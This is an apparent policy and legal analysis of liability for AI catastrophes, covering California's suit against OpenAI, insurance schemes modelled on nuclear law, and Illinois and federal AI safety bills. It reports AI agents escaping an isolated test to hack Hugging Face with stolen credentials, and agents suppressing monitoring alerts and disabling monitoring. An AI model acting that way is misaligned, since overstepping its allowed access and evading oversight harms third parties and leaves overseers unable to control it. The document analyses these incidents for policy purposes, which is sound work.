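On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. The suit followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's account in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

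He counts the break-in as one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The case is at its earliest stage.

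Bonta relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public, such as health or safety. Unlike a victim suing for negligence, the state does not have to identify an injured person and trace that person's loss to OpenAI. A victim's suit usually ends in a payment to that victim, but the state mainly wants a judge to order the company to change how it works. It also seeks civil penalties and any profits from the risky conduct.

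The difference matters for biological misuse because a state can sue after a near miss, when there is no injured person to bring a claim. An attorney general could then ask a court to order better safeguards.

The order is probably a bigger threat to OpenAI than the penalties, which California's competition law generally limits to $2,500 per violation. Eighty violations would cost at most $200,000, although the state could argue that there were many more, for example by counting each misled customer. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. Florida's claims include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Its Attorney General also wants Altman held personally liable.

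California's case avoids the problem of the intervening criminal, since the agents belonged to OpenAI. Carelessness may also be easier to show. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the software. A court might make the same inference about agents that escape from a test designed to contain them. A user's crime is weaker evidence of fault, because some users will get past even good safeguards.

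But public nuisance is an uncertain basis for controlling a technology. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. Even if Bonta wins, a judge would have to decide what safe AI development requires and supervise OpenAI's compliance. The judge would act much like a regulator, but only after the break-in, and the order would not bind OpenAI's rivals.

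### The same obstacles after a biological attack

Victims of a biological attack would first have to find out who did it and which AI model, if any, the attacker had used. Van Rootselaar died, but the authorities knew who she was, and OpenAI could look up her accounts. The government took almost seven years to name Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters. Without a name, victims would not know which company's records to request.

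Once a suspect was identified, a court could order an AI company to hand over the suspect's conversations. In a copyright case in January 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised chat logs. But the developer of an open-weight model might have no logs.

Records might also show that an attacker had several sources of help. Suppose the attacker lacked one piece of knowledge and got it from three chatbots. Each developer could truthfully say that its model made no difference, because either of the others would have been enough. When all the defendants were careless, courts can still hold each of them liable. For example, if two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, each can be liable even though the other fire would have destroyed it anyway. Courts have disagreed about whether a careless defendant is excused when the other sufficient cause was innocent,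 such as a published textbook.

If victims knew that a chatbot had helped the attackers but not which one, they might ask a court to divide the damages among AI developers by market share. California's Supreme Court allowed this in 1980 for women harmed by a drug, made by many companies, that their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The approach suited that case because the pills were identical, but AI models differ in the information they can provide and the questions they refuse to answer, so a developer's market share would be a poor measure of the chance that its model had helped.

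Other companies could share the blame for a biological attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that one company may supply the AI model, another the biological material, and a third the laboratory work. A developer could argue that a DNA supplier had the last good chance to stop the attack, much as OpenAI points to police and mental-health services in British Columbia. The victims could still win, since the law can hold several careless parties responsible for one injury, but the dispute would make the trial longer and more expensive.

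A contagious disease could also harm people in dozens of countries. The Tumbler Ridge suits involve victims in one country and a company in another, and the first major dispute is about where to hold the trial. After an epidemic, courts might have to apply the laws of many countries and collect evidence from each. Having victims in so many countries could help those who want to sue in California, because no single foreign court would be an obvious alternative. It would not help them show which infections came from the attack, especially if the disease already occurred naturally.

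### Risk reports as evidence against their authors

A victim usually has to show that the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the particular attacker or date. Developers' public warnings, such as Anthropic's risk reports, should make this easier to prove after a biological attack than after most crimes. But the reports would not prove a developer negligent, because they also describe its precautions.

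California is already using OpenAI's disclosures as evidence that the company knew about the danger. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's October announcement that agents working inside it had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as its research, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI offers its publications as proof that it takes the problem seriously. Both uses are reasonable, because a report can show that a company knew about a danger and also that it was trying to deal with it.

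Lawsuits could discourage companies from monitoring for danger, as well as from publishing what they find. OpenAI's own monitoring gave the Tumbler Ridge victims some of their best evidence. If the company had never scanned conversations for threats of violence, the victims could not claim that its staff had ignored a warning. A woman in another suit alleges that OpenAI's safety system had flagged her stalker for "mass casualty weapons" before a human reviewer restored his account.

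Anthropic could face a similar claim if someone it had banned over biological research later carried out an attack. It would have a better defence in the one case where it said it had shared its findings with governments, because plaintiffs could not accuse it of failing to pass on the warning.

Keeping quiet also carries legal risk. A court can force a company to hand over unpublished test results, and a jury may think worse of a company that hid them. A developer that doesn't test at all can be liable for dangers it should have discovered. Secrecy is also part of the case against OpenAI, which Bonta accuses of misleading the public. On balance, the threat of lawsuits probably gives a well-known developer good reason to test its models and fix the faults it finds, but a weaker reason to write frankly about those it hasn't fixed.

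Legislatures have protected candour in other fields. Federal law bars plane crash victims from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, although they can still use the underlying facts. British Columbia does not let courts treat an apology as an admission of fault. California protects expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault, so Altman's apology for failing to alert the police could be more useful to plaintiffs in a San Francisco court than in a Vancouver one.

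A similar rule for AI could require every developer to report test results that show danger, while barring victims from using the reports themselves as proof of negligence. Careful companies would be at less of a disadvantage against rivals that say nothing. But the rule would take useful evidence away from victims, and it would make the public safer only if somebody with the power to stop a release read the reports.

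## Nuclear accidents: insurance and shared payment for losses no company can cover

A victim who wins in court can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. The United States has addressed this problem for nuclear power since 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that electricity companies had refused to invest in reactors until insurance limited what an accident could cost them. Several proposals for AI borrow from the Act, though a biological attack could be far larger than a reactor accident and much harder to trace.

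### How the Price-Anderson Act pays victims

The Act provides money in layers. The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
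| Surcharge | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | About $750 million |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more | No set amount |

The first three layers total about $16.3 billion. Once payments pass 15% of the fund, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first, which protects people whose claims arrive late.

Owners buy the first layer in advance, for an average of about $1.5 million a year per site. They pay into the second only after an accident that costs more than $500 million, so most of the $16.3 billion is money they have promised but not yet paid. Victims could wait years for some of it. In 2004, when the limits were lower, GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* reported that owners would owe up to $95.8 million per plant but no more than $10 million in any one year.

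According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), reactor owners also accept all liability for damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident. Victims still have to show that the accident caused their losses, but they can generally avoid arguing over whether anyone was careless.

The first layer worked quickly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later repaid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in all, well within the $140 million then available, so the accident did not test the second layer. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

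### Better compensation, weaker incentives

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage, and the company at fault owns one reactor and $5 billion of other assets. Without the Act or insurance, victims could collect at most $5 billion and the company would lose everything. Under the Act, its insurers pay $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors split the rest equally, at $100 million per reactor. Victims receive the full $10 billion, but the company at fault pays only $100 million, the same as any other company with one reactor.

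The cap matters more in a larger accident. If the damage came to $100 billion, the layers of coverage would fall almost $84 billion short, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. EBSCO notes that critics call the Act a government subsidy to the nuclear industry because owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents.

Two other pressures on nuclear operators make up for some of the lost incentive to prevent accidents. An accident can destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors and can shut them down. An AI developer would still have its model after an attack, and no American agency licenses AI models as the commission licenses reactors.

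The second layer also gives owners a reason to watch each other, because a company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The industry also has a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, which covers damage to the plants themselves. Trout and colleagues consider this insurer critical to the industry's efforts to police itself.

### What insurers cover now

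Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because insurance under the Price-Anderson Act covers them. Insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI as well, but nothing has replaced that coverage.

By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). One insurer's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. However, some insurers have no current plans to use the exclusions they got approved, and cover for bodily injury caused by faulty AI remains available. Many older policies also cover AI because they don't mention it. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine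 Sharkey expect a proper market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

However, little insurance is available to the leading AI developers. OpenAI reportedly has up to about $300 million in coverage for new kinds of AI risk, which is less than the law requires for a single nuclear site.

In 2006, after the SARS outbreak, insurers began excluding viruses and bacteria from many American commercial property policies. Most courts later rejected businesses' claims for income lost during the COVID-19 pandemic, and insurers responded to it by broadening their exclusions. Health and life insurance generally still pay when a customer falls ill or dies in an epidemic, so the worst gaps in coverage are for lost business and liability to other people. A company sued over an AI-assisted biological attack could be denied coverage under separate exclusions for AI and disease.

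CSIS groups pandemics with terrorism and nuclear accidents as risks that private insurers cannot carry without government support. But Congress did not pass a pandemic insurance scheme proposed in 2020.

### Making rival developers share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes the closest AI equivalent to the second layer of nuclear coverage. If a leading developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, unlike reactor owners, who pay equally.

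Suppose five developers have $100 billion each and a biological disaster does $1 trillion of harm. Sharing payment would raise the most that victims could collect from $100 billion to $500 billion. The developer whose model helped the attacker would still lose only its own $100 billion, so its incentive to buy safeguards would not change. The other four could together lose $400 billion. If better safeguards at the first developer cut the yearly chance of disaster by half a percentage point, and victims won half of their suits, those safeguards would save the other four an average of $1 billion a year.

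The preventive benefit therefore depends on whether rivals can inspect each other's models and insist on changes. Friedman suggests they could agree to outside audits and share safety tools, with an exemption from competition law if needed. That seems possible, but AI companies guard their methods closely, and it could be hard to tell a rival's safety complaint from an attempt to slow a competitor down.

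Setting each company's share would also be difficult. Friedman suggests a formula based on measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These are crude measures of the risk of biological misuse, because a large company with strong biology filters could owe far more than a small one that released a capable model without any.

A larger problem for victims is that developers share the payment only after a court has found one of them liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Everyone knows which reactor failed after a nuclear accident, but investigators of a biological attack might never identify the model used, especially if it was open-weight, and developers would then owe nothing. If investigators did identify the model, its developer might be a foreign company outside the scheme. American developers would then have to pay for a company they had no power to inspect, or victims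 would go uncompensated. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about testing makes liability harder to establish even when the model is known.

### Compulsory insurance and government support

The compulsory insurance Weil wants would resemble car insurance, which AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* offers as a model for AI. But existing insurance covers developers only up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

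Two proposals would bring in more money. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading developers own a mutual insurer that would set standards and review incidents. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) favours catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Because the bonds raise the money before a disaster, compensation does not depend on the company staying solvent. But investors charge a lot to take on this risk, and Trout and colleagues note that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of insurance cover for cyberattacks.

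Trout and colleagues think private insurance could handle disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They expect governments to provide most of the cover for anything much larger, including biological catastrophes. They concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse. An insurer can test a model's filters, but it knows little about how many people want to carry out an attack. The concession is fairly persuasive because Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance.

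CSIS proposes an AI version of the nuclear scheme, in which private insurance would pay first, then an industry fund, then the federal government. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with roughly $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, but it considers the order of the layers more important than the exact amounts. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the scheme now but wait for better data on losses before starting it.

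The law would have to define exactly which events it covers. The drug company Merck's insurers disputed about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack because its policies excluded acts of war, and the case settled only in 2024. After an outbreak, officials might have to decide whether someone had started it deliberately and whether AI had made a difference. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect for the anthrax letters, even though the attack was clearly deliberate.

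Congress could avoid the second question by covering every biological attack, whether or not the attacker used AI. Victims would get their money sooner, but developers would be paying for attacks they had nothing to do with, which would weaken the case for charging only them.

Even if the government plans nothing in advance, voters would expect it to help after a catastrophe, so taxpayers already give AI developers a kind of free insurance. If the government charged developers for it beforehand, and charged less for better safeguards, they would at least have a reason to improve. But the risk is so uncertain that the price would be little more than a guess.

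Contagion would also spread the losses to other countries, which these national schemes mostly don't cover. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) draws on nuclear treaties and vaccine-injury funds to suggest ways to compensate people harmed by AI in other countries, but doubts that competing governments would agree to binding rules. The nuclear precedent is modest, since an international convention would add at most about $57 million for an accident in the United States.

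### Several companies behind one attack

Price-Anderson is simple partly because the reactor's owner both controls the danger and accepts the liability. Biology has no obvious equivalent, according to an October 2026 article by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The AI developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows what a project is for, and the laboratory controls the experiment, but none of them has all of this knowledge and control. The article leaves open who could best have prevented the harm and who should pay for it.

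A company that makes DNA to order sees the customer and the order, so it may be in the best position to stop an attack, but an AI developer probably has far more money to compensate victims. If the law put all the liability on the developer, as it does on reactor owners, victims would know whom to sue, but the DNA company would have less reason to check its customers.

The alternative is joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the liable companies and leaves that company to recover the others' shares. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would apply this rule to companies that build or supply an AI product. It would presumably not cover a DNA supplier that had no part in the AI product.

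Contracts complicate the division further. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, complains that developers use them to push liability onto smaller firms. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. Victims could still sue OpenAI directly, but if they sued a small biotechnology firm that had paid $200,000 for the model that year, the firm could recover no more than $200,000 from OpenAI. These disputes may become more common because the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

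Insurers could give each company a separate reason to take care. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has proposed insurance standards for biological research. Under such standards, an insurer might refuse to cover a DNA company that didn't screen its orders, without waiting for a court to decide who was most to blame for an attack.

### Paying without proving fault

The United States has also compensated victims of a terrorist attack without requiring them to prove that anyone had been careless. Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund 11 days after the 2001 attacks, whereas Aum's victims waited 13 years for a state scheme. By 2004 the fund had paid about $7 billion to roughly 5,500 people. Families of the dead received an average of about $2 million, after deductions for life insurance and some other payments. To receive the money, families had to give up the right to sue the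 airlines, and about 97% of those eligible agreed.

Fewer than 100 families sued instead, some because they wanted to find out what had gone wrong. The fund didn't help them find out, and it gave the airlines no reason to improve security. The same law limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they already had. To prevent further attacks, Congress separately created a federal agency to screen passengers.

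Deciding who qualified for the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund was fairly easy at first, because the victims had been at known places on a known day. But many people later fell ill from the dust, so Congress reopened the fund in 2011, and it now accepts claims until 2090. A fund for victims of a contagious disease would be much harder to run, since people could catch the disease months later and in other countries. Genetic tests might link many cases to the attack, but they would not help the family of someone who died of another cause because the hospitals were full.

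At $2 million for each death, the September 11 average, the size of the attack would largely determine who could pay.

| Deaths | Cost at $2 million each | Who could plausibly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 million | One developer's insurance, if the policy covered the attack |
| 10,000 | $20 billion | A shared industry fund |
| 1 million | $2 trillion | Only governments |

These figures leave out injuries and economic losses, which could be much larger. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone, over 600 times the Price-Anderson total.

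Money set aside in advance could therefore compensate victims of an attack that killed hundreds or even thousands of people, and could reach them quickly if they did not have to prove fault. It would do less to prevent an attack, because a fund that pays regardless of fault does not by itself reward developers for being more careful. Linking insurance prices to inspections could restore some of that incentive for participating companies, but not for an open-weight developer outside the scheme. After a pandemic, even compensation would be limited, since a government would have to raise the money from the same population that had suffered the losses.

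## Illinois in 2026: a bill to limit lawsuits and a law to prevent disasters

In 2026 the Illinois legislature considered two bills on AI catastrophes, both of which OpenAI supported. SB 3444 would have protected AI developers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe if they had published safety documents. SB 315, which became law in July, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, follow them and hire independent auditors. It does not change victims' right to sue.

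### The bill that would have limited lawsuits

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February 2026. The bill concerned "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that an advanced AI model had caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system that did something criminal without meaningful human involvement.

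A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on its safety tests at the time of release.

The first condition would have made the biggest difference to victims. Recklessness generally means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, so proving carelessness would not have been enough. For example, a developer might follow its published protocol but have much weaker biology filters than its rivals because nobody there had thought to compare them. A jury could find that developer negligent today, but under SB 3444 the victims would probably have received nothing, and strict liability could not have helped them either.

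Under the bill's threshold, victims' families could have sued a developer for negligence after an attack that killed 99 people and did little damage to property, but not after one that killed 100. At $2 million for each death, a negligent developer would have owed $198 million after the smaller attack and nothing after the larger one. Lawsuits deter poorly when the damages exceed everything a company owns, but the bill would have removed the threat of a negligence suit at a level of damages that a large developer could still easily pay.

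In return, the bill required little of developers. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tested for dangers, what safeguards it used, how it protected its files from theft and how it would watch for harm after release. The bill set no minimum standard for any of these, and developers could redact trade secrets. On a literal reading, developers had to follow the protocol only until release, so one that promised to monitor for misuse and later stopped might have kept its protection. For a new model, a developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated.

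A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models for dangers, including biological ones. Federal testing was the most useful part of the bill because outsiders would have examined the models, but developers did not have to choose that option.

Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $5 billion shows how the bill could have weakened the incentive to spend on safety. Under negligence law, the company had a reason to spend $50 million on an advanced safety programme, because doing so freed it from liability. Under SB 3444, publishing two documents would also have freed it from liability, so it would have had a financial reason to spend only enough to avoid looking reckless.

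The Price-Anderson Act already caps what reactor owners owe, but it also provides victims with a large fund. SB 3444 offered no fund in exchange for the claims it took away.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed

OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also quotes the company as hoping that state laws would "inform a national framework". PPC Land describes OpenAI's support for the bill as a notable shift, because the company had previously mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

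Fear of lawsuits could make developers refuse to answer useful questions from scientists, which is a better argument for some protection than the one OpenAI gave. But this is mainly a problem with strict liability. Under negligence, a careful developer already owes no damages, and SB 3444 would have protected careless developers as well.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That slightly overstates the bill's protection, because developers would still have been liable for reckless or intentional harm. The bill would have given Anthropic the same protection as OpenAI, so opposing it went against Anthropic's narrow financial interest, although the company also competes on its reputation for safety.

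Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

Legal experts sided with Anthropic on SB 3444. Lior told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because a company's liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on its state of mind. This standard is called strict liability, and courts have not yet applied it to AI. But SB 3444 also required less of companies than ordinary negligence law does. Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

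The bill never came to a vote. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back on 22 May to the Assignments Committee, where it had started, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026).

### The law that passed

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It had passed with broad support from both parties, and Springfield Business Journal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its most important duties begin a year later.

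| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Safety plan | Optional, in return for protection from suits | Compulsory for large developers from 2028 |
| Check by outsiders | Optional | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Cost of breaking the plan | Possible loss of protection | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
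| Victims' negligence claims | Blocked if the developer met the conditions | Unchanged |
| Outcome | Returned to committee in May 2026 | Signed in July 2026 |

Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

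The definition excludes information that people could find in "a substantially similar form" without an AI model, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook creates no catastrophic risk under the law. The exception could be hard to apply because much of what AI offers a novice is public information tailored to the person's own problem, such as an explanation of why an experiment failed. A developer could argue that all the facts were already online, and a regulator could answer that the tailored explanation was not.

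Most duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. From 2028, these companies must publish a plan that covers ten subjects, including how they test for dangerous abilities, when they add safeguards and how they protect a model's files. They must follow the plan and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

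The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, while the public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The law also protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so.

Developers must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident: a theft of model files that hurts somebody, a loss of control that hurts somebody, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. None of these covers a person who seeks help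 with a biological weapon and fails. Anthropic would apparently not have had to report any of the five research projects it disclosed in September, so the state may not learn of the near misses that could best warn it of an attack.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties of up to $1 million or $3 million. The law does not let victims sue over a violation, but its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so a victim's family could still sue for negligence and might use the violation as evidence of carelessness.

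SB 315 may also make such suits easier. The Future of Life Institute argues for strict liability partly because victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence. The law requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, so a court could order them to produce it. The law also reduces the advantage of keeping quiet, because every large developer must publish something about its risks.

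California's 2025 law has almost the same definition of catastrophic risk and many of the same duties, but it does not require independent audits. New York's amended RAISE Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same maximum penalties as the Illinois law but does not require audits or protect whistleblowers, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Since developers generally sell the same models throughout the country, Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a national standard in practice.

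### What a rule can do that a lawsuit cannot

Unlike a claim for damages, which requires an injury, safety regulation can stop a disaster before it happens. Under SB 315, the attorney general can act when a developer skips an audit or ignores its own plan, even if its models have never harmed anyone.

A law requiring safeguards also works on companies that could never pay for the harm they might cause. The hypothetical developer with $100 billion had little financial reason to spend $2 billion on safeguards. A law that required them, and let a regulator halt a model that lacked them, would apply equally whether the developer had $100 billion or $1 billion. The regulator would not have to prove how much the developer should pay, or to collect the money.

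Finally, if an inspector finds that a company has turned off its biology filters, the regulator can act without identifying a victim. California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI shares this advantage, but the state could bring it only after the company's agents had broken into somebody else's computers.

SB 315 provides only part of this. It can be enforced before anyone is harmed, but it does not require any particular safeguard or let officials block a dangerous model. Its filing requirement is closer to business registration than to reactor licensing. To operate in Illinois, a developer must file a yearly statement naming its owners and contacts, and the agency that administers the law can fine it $1,000 a day if it doesn't.

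### Thin plans, small penalties and models beyond reach

A state agency is in a weak position by Shavell's test of who knows more about the risk. Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency has far less experience with AI than the companies it will oversee. Letting developers write their own plans is a reasonable response because they know which tests and safeguards suit their models, but it also lets them decide how much safety to promise.

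*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer that commits to strict tests could face a penalty for missing one, while it would be hard to show that a rival with a vague plan had broken it. The law therefore gives a cautious company some reason to promise less. Publishing the plans gives companies a reason to promise more, since researchers, customers and journalists can compare them and embarrass a company whose plan is thin.

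The technology industry also objected to the lack of a common standard, though for a different reason. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. The criticism is fair, but it supports writing such standards at least as much as it supports dropping the audits. Auditors can already check many factual matters, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised before releasing a model.

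The penalties alone are too small to change much. For the smallest company that SB 315 treats as large, a $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of yearly revenue. If following its plan meant delaying a profitable model by several months, the company might find it cheaper to break the plan and pay the penalty. Bad publicity and the risk that a jury would later hear about the violation could be stronger deterrents.

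Open-weight models are a harder problem because neither the company nor the state could add a filter or take the model back after release. SB 315's wording covers these models, since making a model available for others to use, copy or modify counts as deploying it. The developer must report what it thinks the risks are, but it could publish a plan, pass its audit and release the model's files anyway.

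The law makes no exception for foreign developers, but they may escape it in practice. An Illinois court would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States, and people in Illinois could still download its models. A lawsuit would face the same difficulty. The law's thresholds also leave few or none of these duties to small companies and to companies that train capable models with less computing power. This gap is likely to grow as developers learn to use computing power more efficiently.

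### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress could replace the Illinois law or take away the lawsuits it preserved. A federal bill can override, or preempt, a state's safety rules, its victims' claims, or both, depending on the bill's exact wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a law overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also stopped patients from suing for negligence over a device that federal regulators had approved.

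The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft sponsored by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would override state safety rules but still allow lawsuits. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. The Hill's *House lawmakers introduce draft for national AI framework* (2026) reports that the draft expressly preserves common law remedies, which are claims developed by courts, such as negligence.

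The draft would replace the state rules with similar national ones. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists published plans that developers must follow, incident reports, outside audits and civil penalties. Courts could order companies to comply. The penalties would be much heavier than in the states, at up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company that went 100 days without a required audit could owe up to $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

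In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a stronger bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the developer could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cruz has said the talks concern biological and nuclear threats.

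The phrase "duty of care" comes from negligence law, where it lets an injured person sue, but under this bill the government would do much of the enforcing. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. That authority, together with the power to block a release, would come much closer than SB 315 to regulation that can stop a disaster.

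The Senate bill would override state AI laws, but its effect on lawsuits was unclear in mid-September because the negotiators had not published a text. If a new federal duty replaced the state one and only the government could enforce it, victims of an attack could lose the negligence claims that SB 315 protects. If the bill copied the June draft's exception for common law remedies, victims would keep those claims and could try to use a breach of the federal duty as evidence. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the sides differed over how far the law should go, and Stan describes a dispute about who should run the safety tests.

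The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers AI agents that act against their developers' wishes. If the experts are right, relying on lawsuits would require legislation too.

Two proposals from October would expand liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would do nothing for the victims of a biological attack. On 7 October Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The act aims to clarify who is liable when AI agents cause harm, according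 to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

The CLAIM Act could help people who never used the product, including most victims of a biological attack. But if it covers only what agents do, it might not help the family of someone killed by a person who had asked a chatbot for advice. The draft is meant to add to developers' liability, while SB 3444 would limit it. The final text's wording on preemption would determine whether victims could also keep their existing state claims.

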